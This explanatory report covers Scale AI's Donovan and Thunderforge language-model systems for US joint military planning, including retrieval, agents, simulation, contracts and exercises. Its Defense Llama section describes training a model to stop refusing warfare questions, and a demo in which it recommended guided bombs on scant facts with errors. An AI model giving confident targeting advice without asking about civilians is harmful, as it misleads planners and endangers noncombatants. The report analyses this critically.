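# Scale AI's Donovan and Thunderforge: Language Models in US Military Planning

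## How US joint staffs write war plans, and where language models could help

Donovan and Thunderforge are two systems that the American company Scale AI builds for the US military. Both are based on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to a prompt. Donovan, available since May 2023, lets defense and intelligence staff ask questions about their own documents. Thunderforge is a prototype project that aims to bring AI agents (software in which a model pursues a goal over several steps) into the planning of military operations. Scale won the project in March 2025, with Microsoft and the defense company Anduril as partners.

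### Who plans, and for what

The United States has 11 combatant commands, each a headquarters that directs forces from all the services in one region or for one function. Scale is testing Thunderforge at two of them, Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM) and European Command (EUCOM). Each commander has a staff divided into numbered directorates, labeled J for "joint". The J2 (intelligence) assesses what an adversary has and might do, the J3 (operations) runs current operations, and the J5 (plans) writes plans for what might happen later. *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a paper in which Scale AI makes the case for its own products, traces this division of labor to Napoleon's staff of 1803. Each directorate gives the commander its own judgment, and the commander weighs these judgments and decides.

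Much of the J5's work is contingency planning, which prepares for wars that may never happen. Its most elaborate product is the operation plan, or OPLAN, which is kept until needed. Crisis planning starts after something has gone wrong. *All According to Plan* (Hammond, Dean and Delts, 2025) describes it as quickly turning an existing plan into orders and adapting it to events. Scale AI's description puts more emphasis on cases where no plan fits and the staff has to build on whatever concepts exist. Both situations occur. An existing plan gives the staff a starting point in a crisis, but it is less useful if its assumptions are out of date.

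### Seven steps and an island

Joint staffs learn a seven-step method called the Joint Planning Process. In a hypothetical example, a typhoon has cut off an island that a larger neighbor claims, and the neighbor's patrol boats have begun to turn back merchant ships. Washington tells the combatant command to get 2,000 tons of food, water and medicine ashore within ten days and to protect the ships carrying the supplies.

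1. Planning initiation. The order arrives. The commander tells the staff how long it has and what to rule out from the start, and the J5 pulls together a team from intelligence, operations and logistics. The product is the commander's initial guidance, together with a warning to the units likely to go.

2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the task really is. Delivering supplies is the stated part. Clearing debris from the harbor and getting permission to fly over a third country are parts that nobody wrote down. The team lists its forces (two cargo ships, one destroyer, six transport aircraft) and its limits (stay out of the neighbor's waters, do not fire first). It also lists its assumptions, the things it cannot know but must take as true in order to carry on: that the pier survived the storm, say, and that the patrol boats will harass but not shoot. The product is a mission statement,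 one or two sentences on who does what, when, where and why, plus a set of assumptions that somebody has to keep checking.

3. Course of action development. A course of action (COA) is one candidate way of doing the job. The first sends both ships to the main harbor in a single escorted convoy. The second flies everything in, and here arithmetic intervenes: six aircraft with 15 tons each, twice a day, deliver 180 tons a day, so 2,000 tons takes more than eleven days. The staff changes it so that aircraft bring the medicine and water while the ships follow with the rest. A third unloads offshore into landing craft and uses the beaches. The product is a small set of COAs that could each work and that differ in more than detail.

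4. COA analysis and wargaming. Now the staff plays each COA against the opponent's likely moves. Someone from the J2 takes the neighbor's side and anchors patrol boats across the channel. The destroyer goes forward to clear a way, which leaves the cargo ships behind it with no escort. So the convoy needs a second escort or another route. The product is a repaired set of COAs and a list of decision points, such as the hour by which the commander must choose between the harbor and the beaches.

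5. COA comparison. The staff scores each COA against criteria fixed beforehand, perhaps speed, danger to the crews and the chance of a shooting incident. The product is a recommendation.

6. COA approval. The commander picks one, merges two or sends the staff back to work. With a task this touchy, the Secretary of Defense would probably want a look as well. The product is a decision.

7. Plan or order development. The staff writes the chosen COA out in full, with annexes on intelligence, logistics, communications and much else. For a contingency the product is a plan for the shelf. Here it is an order, and the ships sail.

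Staffs don't always move through these steps in order. For example, if a logistics officer learns during the seventh step that the cargo ships draw nine meters but the pier can only take ships drawing seven, the staff has to return to the third step.

### Why it takes two years

Scale AI writes that planning a theater-level operation can take up to two full years, and that even small adjustments can take months. Scale has an interest in that figure because it sells software meant to shorten the process. Hammond's team, a group of Army engineers whose leader spent eight years in the Joint Staff's war plans division, gives a longer estimate of around 24 to 36 months, but they build planning software too. Robert Klein, a war planner on the Joint Staff, was already calling the "24-month contingency planning cycle" too slow in a 2007 article in *Joint Force Quarterly*, fifteen years before ChatGPT.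 He was also arguing for a reform of his own, though it didn't involve language models. Two years seems about right for a large contingency plan. For planning in a crisis, Klein gave a range of days to months.

The two-year figure partly reflects the schedule for issuing guidance, not just time spent writing. Formal guidance on which contingencies the commands should plan for has traditionally come every two years, and the commands are expected to write and review their plans within that cycle.

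Reformers always cite Iraq. In November 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, flew to Tampa to hear General Tommy Franks present OPLAN 1003, the invasion plan. According to Klein, the plan was written in 1996, updated in 1998, and essentially repeated the 1991 war, with a slow buildup to a force of 500,000. Its assumptions no longer matched the intelligence, but it was the only plan available. Hammond and colleagues say that updating it took about 16 months, but that is the whole period from the Tampa meeting to the invasion in March 2003, including the diplomacy and deployment. The plan's outdated state in 2001 is stronger evidence for the reformers' case.

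Klein attributes the delay mainly to how planning was organized, not to slow writing. Headquarters planned one after another, and their planners had to travel to meet in person. The data they needed was in separate compartments. Staffs checked late whether forces and transport could support a COA, so a failed check meant redoing earlier work, as with the pier. Other government agencies usually joined after the base plan was approved, and political leaders came in at the end, when there was only one option to consider.

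Rumsfeld's answer, approved in December 2005, was Adaptive Planning. Its central idea was the "living plan", which planners would keep current on a shared network. They would get automatic alerts when an assumption failed, and the top-priority plans would be reviewed at least every six months. Twenty years on, Hammond and colleagues judge that the initiative has yet to succeed. Plans are still kept in Microsoft Office and PDF files, and moving their contents into the systems that tactical units use is slow and causes errors. Planning teams are often temporary and spend most of their time on the latest crisis.

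Scale AI describes another bottleneck at the fourth step. The Pentagon owns hundreds of simulation models that could test a COA, but they need specialists, can take days per run and produce results that are hard to read. The company says that in a crisis, staffs often drop rigorous modeling first. The island team would then wargame through discussion around a table.

Some of these causes look like good targets for software, including the retyping, the scattered data, the late feasibility checks and perhaps the queue for the simulators. But a language model can't shorten the wait for an ally's consent or for an hour with the Secretary. To predict how much time AI could save, one would most want to know how the two years divide between these two kinds of delay, and the published figures don't break that down. Scale AI itself now says the Pentagon's main constraint is culture and organization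 rather than technology. The living plan also reappears in the company's 2026 paper, as something that agents may be able to deliver in the future.

### What a language model does, and what an agent adds

An LLM writes by repeatedly adding a small piece of text that its training has made likely, and nothing in that procedure checks whether the result is true. If the answer appeared many times in the training data, the likely continuation is usually true. If it appeared rarely or not at all, the model can still write something false that reads like a confident answer, which is usually called a hallucination. Hallucinations are a risk in war planning because much of the important information is secret or too recent to be in the training data.

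The common remedy is retrieval. Software splits a collection of documents into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the user's question and places them in the prompt, so that the model can answer from them and cite its sources. Donovan works this way when it answers questions about a user's own documents. Retrieval helps a great deal, but it does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a planner on the island team asks how deep the water is at the pier, and the system finds a port survey and answers nine meters, with a citation. The answer matches the survey, but it is wrong if the survey predates the typhoon and the harbor has since silted up. The search might also have picked up a passage about a different pier, or the documents might contain no depth at all and the model might supply a plausible one. All of these answers read equally well. The planner can catch the error by opening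 the source and considering its date, but that takes some of the time the tool was supposed to save. Scale AI concedes that LLM outputs "can be persuasive but often aren't auditable".

The Belfer Center's *AI’s New Frontier in War Planning*, a 2024 opinion piece by two military fellows, Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey, distinguishes an ordinary LLM, which needs a fresh prompt for each simple task, from an agent, which uses the same kind of model to work through a series of tasks toward an objective. Scale AI describes a loop in which the agent interprets the situation, acts, observes the result and updates. It acts mostly by calling tools, such as a database, a piece of code or a simulator. For example, the planner could ask whether the convoy can finish unloading by day six. The agent would look up how much water the ships draw, fetch the tide tables and run a transport model. If it found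 that the second ship would miss the tide, it would try an earlier departure and report back. A human "in the loop" approves each step, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene.

Tools prevent some errors by letting a model look up a ship's draft in a database instead of inventing it, or use a calculator instead of guessing at division. But if an agent feeds the simulator the nine-meter figure from the old survey, it will get back an unloading time stated to the hour, and the bad number will be harder to spot than it was in a sentence with a citation. Asking the model to explain itself is also a weak safeguard. Scale AI warns that a convincing rationale can hide an error or an adversary's manipulation, and wants assurance to be based on tests of behavior instead.

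Even a simulator with correct inputs has limits. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) studies COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action for a related staff procedure, the military decision-making process. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, accepts that AI can speed up planning, but he worries that staffs will trust anything expressed as a number, even though morale, leadership and surprise are hard to measure. He cites Vietnam, where units inflated enemy body counts to please their superiors and the Pentagon read the totals as progress. By one later account, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure. In the island task, a model is well suited to calculating tonnage and tides but not to predicting whether a nervous patrol-boat captain will open fire, and the operation's outcome may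 depend on that decision.

Farnell and Coffey suggest six ways agents could help: recommending where to position forces, reordering target lists as conditions change, spotting shortages of fuel or munitions before they affect operations, keeping the enemy's point of view in COA development, passing the commander's intent across the force, and drafting the orders that follow from a plan. They call drafting orders the most fundamental and expect it to save hundreds of working hours in every planning cycle, though they offer no trial to support that figure. Scale AI regards that paperwork as something AI already does easily, and says Thunderforge is meant for the steps that take judgment, above all COA development.

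A proposed course of action (COA) is much harder to check than a drafted order, because an officer can compare the order line by line with the approved plan, but there is no such original for the COA. The staff can wargame the COA, but if the system that proposed it also sets up the simulation and summarizes the results, a mistaken assumption in the COA can go undetected in the wargame too.

### The offices and the contracts

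Two Pentagon offices matter to how the military buys such systems. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), founded in 2015 and based in Silicon Valley, contracts with commercial technology firms for prototypes. It chose Scale for Thunderforge. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the Pentagon's central AI office.

Both can use other transaction agreements, flexible contracts outside the normal procurement rules. An agency can use one to pay for a prototype and, if it succeeds, another to pay for production, often without a new competition. The dollar figure in the announcement is often a contract ceiling, the most the government may spend under the agreement. Actual spending can be far lower.

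## Donovan from its 2023 launch to the $500 million agreement of 2026

Scale AI announced Donovan on May 10, 2023, along with its first named military customer, the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters whose units deploy at short notice. The company said Donovan was the first LLM deployed on a classified US government network. In its launch release, which Intelligence Community News reprinted as *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*, Scale said it planned to load over 100,000 pages of the corps' orders, situation reports and intelligence reports so that staff with no coding experience could ask questions about them. It expected the corps to use Donovan to track friendly and enemy forces, connect intelligence with operations, and collect open-source material on places where a crisis might break out.

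Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps' fire support coordinator, said in the launch-day release that the corps would use the system in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Scale also claimed that Donovan could cut the air tasking order cycle, which assigns aircraft to missions, from three days to hours, but it cited no trial. Much of that cycle is spent choosing targets and preparing crews and aircraft, which faster reading doesn't shorten much.

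### How Donovan works

Donovan is a platform built around models that mostly come from other companies. *Data is “Ammo in AI Warfare”*, a July 2023 column in The Cipher Brief, repeats Scale's description of Donovan as three layers. The data layer takes in text, databases, satellite images, emails, slides and PDFs from the customer's network. In the management layer, the customer controls access, audits the model's behavior and connects the data to an LLM that the network's owners have authorized. Most users see the action layer, where they type questions into a chat window, put results on a map, draft reports and send requests to outside systems, which could include surveillance or weapons platforms.

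Scale illustrated this with a made-up case. A naval officer in the Indo-Pacific asks Donovan to map foreign ships' movements over the past 48 hours and flag anything unusual. One ship stands out, so the officer asks for ways to get a closer look, receives a list of satellite passes and requests coverage. The new data show radiation coming from the ship. The officer writes a report for the command, and Donovan can look up the rules of engagement and the available weapons. The columnist concluded that all this could take minutes instead of weeks, but that can only apply to the searching and writing, because the officer has to wait for a satellite to pass over.

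In addition to using retrieval, Scale tunes the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In sales slides, Scale AI (2024) said that the first stage of training supplies information, worked examples then teach skills, and human feedback improves quality. By that account, feedback can make an answer read more like a good staff paper, but the model still needs retrieval to get information about that morning's events.

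Customers can choose which model Donovan uses. An earlier version of Scale AI's *Donovan* page offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command and Meta's Llama 2. The current version shows a screen for comparing models, in which Llama 3.1 has higher factual accuracy than a smaller Gemma model (91 percent to 81 percent) and a lower hallucination rate (14 percent to 24 percent), but Gemma answers faster. Scale doesn't name the test, so the numbers may be only illustrative.

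Donovan's largest change since 2023 is the move from chat to agents. A tool called Agent Factory lets staff build agents without writing code. They write the agent's instructions, then pick the documents it may search, the model, and the outside systems it may call. Scale's sample agent has instructions to act as a military intelligence analyst and always cite sources, and it draws on GDELT, a public database of world events compiled from news reports. Software retrieves relevant passages, a second filter ranks them, and Llama 3.3 writes the answer. Scale also offers ready-made agents, including one that searches for every relevant document, one that pulls addresses out of intelligence text, and one that analyzes artillery capabilities.

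The page now calls these "Super Intelligence (SI) Agents". The wording appears to follow the Pentagon's. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office in a rebrand that President Trump ordered. A buyer cannot judge the agents' capability from the name. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024.

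Scale's promises about speed have changed too. At launch, the company said Donovan would let users plan and act "in minutes instead of weeks". *Scale Public Sector* (2025), its review of the previous year, referred to cutting mission planning "from hours to minutes". Saving hours is a much smaller claim than saving weeks, and Scale gave no measurements for either. The same review, published two months before the Thunderforge award, described linking Donovan to Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control software, for joint staff planning.

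### Who has used it

*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) is the best public description of officers planning with a Scale model, though it predates Donovan. It describes Hermes, an experimental model that Scale volunteers built for an exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Benjamin Jensen taught at the school and Dan Tadross worked for Scale, so neither was a disinterested observer. The students had to design theater-level activities that would deter an adversary without fighting. The team loaded Hermes with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence, trained the students to question it, and recorded their questions.

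Many questions were about economics and politics, such as elections and China's infrastructure investments. Others were about the adversary, such as how a certain country uses its diesel submarines. Jensen and Tadross found the model outstanding on doctrine, which helped students work out adversary courses of action. They noted that LLMs tend to struggle with distances and counting, and warned that people still have to check for false answers. They reported no scores and did not compare the students with teams that worked without Hermes, so the trial shows what planners wanted to ask but not whether Hermes helped them plan better.

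In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the CDAO was testing five LLMs in military exercises. The Pentagon did not name them, but Scale said Donovan was one, according to OODA Loop's summary. According to Mondaq, an AI tool in one test answered an information request in ten minutes, a task that often takes staff hours or days of phone calls and slides. The tool has not been publicly identified, so the result can't be credited to Donovan. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer called an early experiment "highly successful" but said this didn't make the technology "ready for primetime right now", according to the summary in Eponymous Pickle's *U.S. Military Takes Generative AI Out for a Spin* (2023). That October, a Washington Post article in Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that military units and Marine Corps University students were testing Donovan.

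A longer list of users came out by accident. A contractor that ran AI courses for the CDAO had left course materials, including Scale's sales slides, where search engines could find them. The journalist Poulson, in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*, published the find, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had used the documents mainly in a course for its acquisition staff. Scale's slides sort Donovan's "end users" by network:

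- On the network for sensitive but unclassified information: the CDAO, the Joint Staff and Customs and Border Protection.
- On SIPR, the Secret-level network: the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Africa Command, European Command, Northern Command and the Air Force's European headquarters.
- On JWICS, the Top Secret network: the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, still "in progress".

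This list comes from the vendor, and "end user" could mean a whole planning staff or a few people with trial accounts. But Scale showed it to people who work for the customer and could have checked it. The same slides call Donovan a "Digital Staff Officer" and advertise first drafts of courses of action and support for targeting among its functions. None of the accounts of named units describes Donovan drafting a course of action that a commander then chose.

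In its January 2025 review, Scale also reported a contract with the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs the military's supply chain, to automate routine tasks and get answers from the agency's data faster.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) gives more recent evidence of how planners use such tools. It describes four exercises at the Marine Command and Staff College in which a small number of students had an LLM tool. The paper does not name the vendor, so the tool may not have been Donovan. The students used it most during mission analysis and less in the later steps, although those who kept using it reported better answers. In small groups they often asked each other instead. They turned to the tool more readily outside their own specialty, and one artillery officer was much keener on it when he played a logistics or information planner. This makes sense because novices have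 more to learn from a general answer than experts do, though they are also less likely to notice that the answer is wrong.

### Defense Llama

In November 2024 Scale added Defense Llama to Donovan. The model is a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale trained further on military doctrine, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and Pentagon policy. In the announcement, Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the company offered it for planning military or intelligence operations and understanding an adversary's weaknesses. A later product page, Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, also lists "target analysis", but the example under that heading is a defensive question about how an adversary might attack an American base and what could stop the attack. Meta's terms had prohibited military use of Llama until the day of the announcement, when the company opened its models to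 US defense and security agencies.

Scale built the model because ordinary LLMs kept refusing to answer questions about warfare. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Tadross, by then Scale's head of federal delivery, explained that developers train commercial models to avoid such questions, which is sensible for the general public. But he said an officer who asks for help in an exercise and is told to seek a diplomatic solution will "slam the laptop closed". Scale's engineers trained the model on examples of answers they wanted, and used human feedback to bring its tone closer to the intelligence agencies' style guides.

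Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama beside an unnamed commercial model. He asked both models which munition a planner should choose against a hardened structure near a civilian facility. The commercial model's reply was an apology and a refusal. Defense Llama produced a long answer covering factors such as the distance to civilian buildings. Tadross said some users in combatant commands already had access to Defense Llama, but he would not name units or networks.

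Weapons experts were much less impressed by a similar example on Scale's website. In it, a user asked which guided bombs would destroy a concrete building while limiting the damage around it, and the model recommended several. The Intercept (2024) showed the example to former military specialists and other munitions experts, who found factual errors in the answer and called it too general to be useful. They objected more fundamentally to the question, which said almost nothing about the building and assumed the type of weapon in advance, and which a trained officer would have challenged. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs a weapons research firm, thought a nonspecialist would be less likely to question the wrong details. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, was sure that no American targeting unit makes these decisions with such a model, because a team of experts works through them.

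Scale replied that the image only showed that a customized LLM can respond to military questions, and called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical website example as the deployed model's output. It then added the caption "for demo purposes only". Meta declined to comment.

Scale is right that a marketing image is not a test of the product, but someone at the company chose this exchange to show the model at its best, and the objection about the question applies beyond the one image. Scale had set out to remove refusals, and there are at least two kinds. One is refusing to discuss war at all, which makes a model useless to a planner. The other is declining to recommend anything until it has been told what the building is and who is inside, as a good staff officer would. Training against the first kind could easily weaken the second, and tests would have to show whether that happened in Defense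 Llama. Scale writes that it evaluates its defense models on its own benchmarks for military knowledge and terminology, and the CDAO had hired the company earlier in 2024 to develop ways of testing military LLMs.

### Meta's stake and the Pentagon's agreement

Alexandr Wang, who co-founded Scale in 2016 to label data for training AI, was the public face of its defense work and called himself a "China hawk". In June 2025 he left to join Meta, which had invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49 percent stake. Jason Droege became interim chief executive and said that Meta had no "preferential access", according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s investment doesn’t change Scale AI’s priorities, says new CEO* (2025). Scale laid off staff in July amid reports that large partners were pulling back, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, took over as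 chief executive on August 10, 2026. Scale AI's announcement of deSouza's appointment (2026) named Wang as chairman of the board.

Meta owns nearly half of a company that helps the Pentagon choose between Meta's models and their competitors. Donovan also offers other companies' models, and there is no public evidence that Scale has biased the comparison, but a buyer would still have good reason to run its own comparison.

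The Pentagon's business with Scale grew after the Meta deal. In September 2025, after two and a half years of prototype agreements, the CDAO signed a five-year production agreement with a ceiling of $100 million. Kathryn Harris, who heads Scale's defense business, presented it in *From Prototype to Production* (2025) as a way for any part of the department to get Scale's products on networks up to Top Secret. In May 2026 she announced that the ceiling had risen to $500 million because demand had exceeded the original limit. Tadross told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first contract (Bloomberg Government, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026).

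Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, explains how a purchase works. A Navy command that wants Donovan, for example, sends money to the central contracting office and signs a project agreement with Scale at prices the CDAO has already negotiated. The CDAO may pay part of the bill. The command does not have to invite competing bids, which saves a lot of time. Because Donovan doesn't have to beat a rival for each new customer, growth under the agreement is weaker evidence of quality than wins in open competition would be.

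Donovan has more rivals now than in 2023. By May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department's own portal, GenAI.mil, added Grok and ChatGPT alongside Gemini in August. Staff who only want a chatbot need Donovan less than they did at its launch.

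Donovan is only one of the products available under the agreement, which also covers data labeling and computer vision, including the labeling of radar and infrared images so that software can learn to recognize targets. Also included are a platform on which government developers build their own generative AI and short engineering projects. Harris lists customers in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and defense agencies but doesn't say which of them bought Donovan.

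The $500 million is a ceiling. The first project under the agreement was a $40.7 million commitment for AI-ready data, not for Donovan, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). That is about two-fifths of the original ceiling and about 8 percent of the new one. Harris doesn't say how much has been spent so far or how much of it went to Donovan.

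## Thunderforge from its 2024 solicitation to the Pacific exercises of 2025

Donovan's known users mostly use it to search documents and draft text. With Thunderforge, DIU wanted software that would also help staffs generate and test plans. DIU issued a solicitation on August 23, 2024, and gave companies two weeks to respond, according to MeriTalk's *DIU Seeking Generative AI Tools for Thunderforge Effort*.

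DIU asked for a system that could take in large amounts of planning material in many formats, summarize it and find patterns. The system had to draft operation plans, operation orders and concept plans, which are shorter versions of operation plans. DIU also wanted "automated wargaming of courses of action against likely adversary actions" and a comparison of each option's advantages, disadvantages and risks, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative*. Staff had to be able to review, change and compare the system's output.

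The products also had to verify the information the AI supplied, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Seeking Gen AI Solutions to Accelerate, Enhance DOD Joint Planning*. This requirement was demanding because a vendor could meet it only with something outside the model, such as a database or a simulator.

Automated wargaming appeals to the military largely because it allows many more iterations. Earlier in 2024, Lieutenant General David Harris of Air Force Futures, the service's strategy office, said that players who now get three turns against an adversary could instead run thousands of iterations in a single turn. They might discover, for example, that a force belongs in the northern sector rather than the southern one.

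DIU favored companies whose products already ran on networks approved for Secret data and whose employees held Top Secret clearances. According to Scale, Donovan had been on a classified network since 2023, so the company had an advantage over any rival with a good model but no clearances. DIU also told bidders that any production contract might be much larger than the prototype and open to other parts of the department.

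### The award

DIU announced on March 5, 2025 that Scale had won the prototype contract. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* reported that DIU did not disclose the contract's value. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) called the project the Pentagon's "flagship program" for AI in military planning, but its size is hard to judge without knowing the budget.

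Scale leads the project and builds the agents. Anduril is connecting Scale's language models to the modeling and simulation tools in Lattice, and Microsoft supplies other LLMs. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reports that Scale and DIU also mentioned other, unnamed "global" subcontractors and said the system would handle classified information at several levels.

In its announcement, DIU also credited Scale with expertise in testing generative AI, Lisbeth Perez reported in MeriTalk. The company building the agents therefore also brings the expertise to test them. This is common in a prototype, where developers need to find faults quickly, but a commander deciding whether to rely on the system would want test results from someone else.

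The first users were to be INDOPACOM and EUCOM, where DIU already had staff. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* listed the initial uses as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theater and making strategic assessments. If the technology met expectations, DIU planned to extend it to all 11 combatant commands.

### One course of action, from question to rerun

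In its January 2026 paper, Scale AI describes a system with three layers. Planners type questions in plain language into the top layer. In the middle layer, agents send requests to simulators and turn the results into an answer. The bottom layer consists of simulation models that specialists have validated for a particular use.

SAFE-SiM, from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is one of the first simulators to be added to the system. It can simulate a whole theater from the seafloor to space, including cyberattacks and jamming, faster than real time. Analysts use it to compare mixes of forces and to work out what a plan requires from the supply system. Scale expects to eventually connect its agents to all of the Pentagon's modeling tools. The 2025 announcements had said that Anduril's Lattice would do the modeling, and neither company has publicly explained how the work is divided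 between Lattice and SAFE-SiM.

The island task from the first section, with made-up numbers, can show how the layers work together. The staff plans to send 600 tons of supplies by air and 1,400 tons on the two cargo ships, which reach the pier at the end of day five. The pier can unload 300 tons a day, so the ships would be empty about eight hours before the ten-day deadline.

A planner asks how likely the supplies are to arrive on time if the patrol boats try to block the channel. An agent translates the question into inputs for the simulator: the speed and cargo of each ship, the unloading rate, the number of flights, a range of weather conditions, and a rule for how the patrol boats behave. The simulator runs the ten days a thousand times, varying the weather and the delays in the channel. The supplies arrive on time in 550 of the runs.

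Next, an agent reviews the results and reports that nearly all the failures involve a delay of more than eight hours. The planner can ask follow-up questions, such as whether storms or patrol boats caused more of the long delays. Another agent then moves 400 tons from the ships to the aircraft, which have room to spare, and starts a second set of runs. The ships now need only three days and eight hours to unload, so the plan can absorb a delay of forty hours, and it succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs.

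A logistics officer could do the cargo arithmetic on paper, but could not work through a thousand combinations of weather, tides and patrol boats that way in a morning. The staff would ordinarily take such a question to simulation specialists called operations research analysts. Scale says its agents let planners run the simulation models themselves, and that staffs can then validate a course of action in hours or days instead of weeks or months.

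### What the simulator can catch

Bryce Goodman, a contractor who leads Thunderforge for DIU, has acknowledged the main weakness of plans generated by language models. IEEE Spectrum interviewed him for an article excerpted at length in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. According to the article, an LLM might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Goodman noted that such output seems thoughtful until somebody questions the reasoning and finds it logically incoherent.

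The design offers two defenses, simulation and human review. Simulation deals well with the Australian example, because a simulator with a map would stop the ship at the coast. More generally, an LLM can write that a convoy will arrive on Tuesday without calculating anything, but a simulator has to move the convoy hour by hour at a speed the ships can reach, and the plan fails if they run out of fuel on the way. This is a better check than asking the model whether its own plan makes sense.

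But some incoherent plans are physically possible. A plan might put a destroyer at the head of the convoy in order to look unthreatening. The ships can carry out that plan, and only a person (or perhaps another agent) would object that leading with a destroyer looks threatening.

As with the outdated port survey, a wrong input can spoil the simulation. Suppose the typhoon wrecked one of the pier's two cranes and the planners don't know. With one crane unloading 150 tons a day, the ships' remaining 1,000 tons take almost seven days to unload, and the improved plan misses the deadline even if the patrol boats never leave port. Yet the plan succeeded in 900 of 1,000 simulated runs, because every run used the same wrong unloading rate, and more runs wouldn't reveal the error. With the correct rate, the staff would have put most of the cargo on the aircraft.

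The rule for the patrol boats depends on someone's judgment of how much the neighbor will risk. Scale writes that simulation will let commanders act on "tested, probability-weighted analysis". In the island case, 90 percent is the share of simulated runs that succeeded. It is the real probability of success only if the inputs, including that judgment, are about right.

Scale wants to go much further than two sets of runs, with agents that work through thousands or even hundreds of thousands of permutations, which it calls a planning "multiverse", so that planners can pick the courses of action most likely to succeed. A search that wide would probably find options no staff would have thought of, but it would also favor plans that benefit from the simulator's errors. If the simulator makes unloading on beaches look quicker than it is, plans that use beaches will rank too high, and the more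 plans the agents try, the more likely it is that the top one owes its place to such an error. The best-scoring plans therefore need the closest look, preferably from someone who knows how the simulator works.

An analyst used to take part in every simulator run. Scale argues that analysts who no longer have to load data will have more time for difficult problems, and it compares the change to the graphical interface, which let ordinary people use computers without typing commands. The comparison is fair with regard to access, but a good analyst also checks where the crane figure came from and whether the simulator suits the question. If an agent translates a planner's question slightly wrongly, the simulator's result will be correct for a different question, and a planner without modeling experience may not notice.

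Other groups have chosen a more modest use for the same combination. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory was building classified versions of two AI wargaming systems, GenWar and SAGE, in 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025), experts at the laboratory regard wargames as a low-risk, high-payoff way to use LLMs now. A bad move in a wargame probably does little harm and may even teach the players something, but Thunderforge's wargames feed into plans that forces might have to carry out.

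### Drafting, proposing and criticizing

Descriptions of Thunderforge's purpose have differed. Drafting plans and orders was prominent in the 2024 solicitation, and when Scale AI won the award, it and DIU still told Breaking Defense that the system would help with drafting. By January 2026, Scale AI was writing that Thunderforge was "not focused on" the paperwork and emphasizing the development of courses of action.

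IEEE Spectrum's article gives a third version, in which several agents criticize a plan from the standpoints of different military domains and flag weaknesses the human planners have overlooked. For the island convoy, one agent might warn that the ships have no protection from submarines, and another that the aircraft will use up the island's fuel.

These accounts are compatible if the finished system does all three jobs, and a prototype can reasonably change direction in eighteen months. Scale also had a commercial reason to move away from drafting. Pentagon staff can now get a first draft from the general chatbots on GenAI.mil, so a company that wants a separate contract for planning software has to offer more than drafting.

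Still, a buyer should know which job comes first, because the errors have different consequences. A bad draft wastes an editor's time. When an agent critiques a plan that people wrote, a false alarm means some extra checking, and a missed weakness leaves them about where they were, provided they are still looking for weaknesses themselves. An agent that proposes courses of action has more influence, because the staff starts from its options and may never consider a good one that it leaves out.

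### The Pacific exercises

INDOPACOM was using language models before it received Thunderforge. In February 2025 its commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, called the command "an AI-enabled headquarters" that used an LLM, Defense One reported. He said AI was helping commanders decide but was not a replacement for human decisions.

That spring the command brought AI tools into Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters and subordinate commands fight a simulated enemy. The exercise also helps certify the subordinate commands as ready for combat. The 2025 exercise had two parts, and the staff used AI tools for the first time in the April part. Shortly before the second part, Bob Stephenson, INDOPACOM's director of requirements and resources, explained the plan for it in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. The staff would combine its existing reasoning models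 with Thunderforge, which would provide agents, simulation and the assessment of courses of action.

Stephenson was describing a future event, at a conference that Scale hosted. IEEE Spectrum later reported that INDOPACOM had tested "some of" Thunderforge's capabilities in a tabletop exercise in June. The article didn't name the exercise, but the timing fits the second part of Pacific Sentry. The article described the project as still in its early stages and used the future tense for the links to internal databases and SAFE-SiM. The June test may therefore have involved little of the cycle of runs and reruns that Scale described seven months later.

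Neither INDOPACOM nor Scale has published results from the exercise, so it is unknown how many planners used Thunderforge, which agents they tried, or whether anyone changed a plan because of one. Even good results would be hard to interpret because the staff was using other AI tools at the same time. Scale now recommends that the Pentagon compare planning staffs with and without agents.

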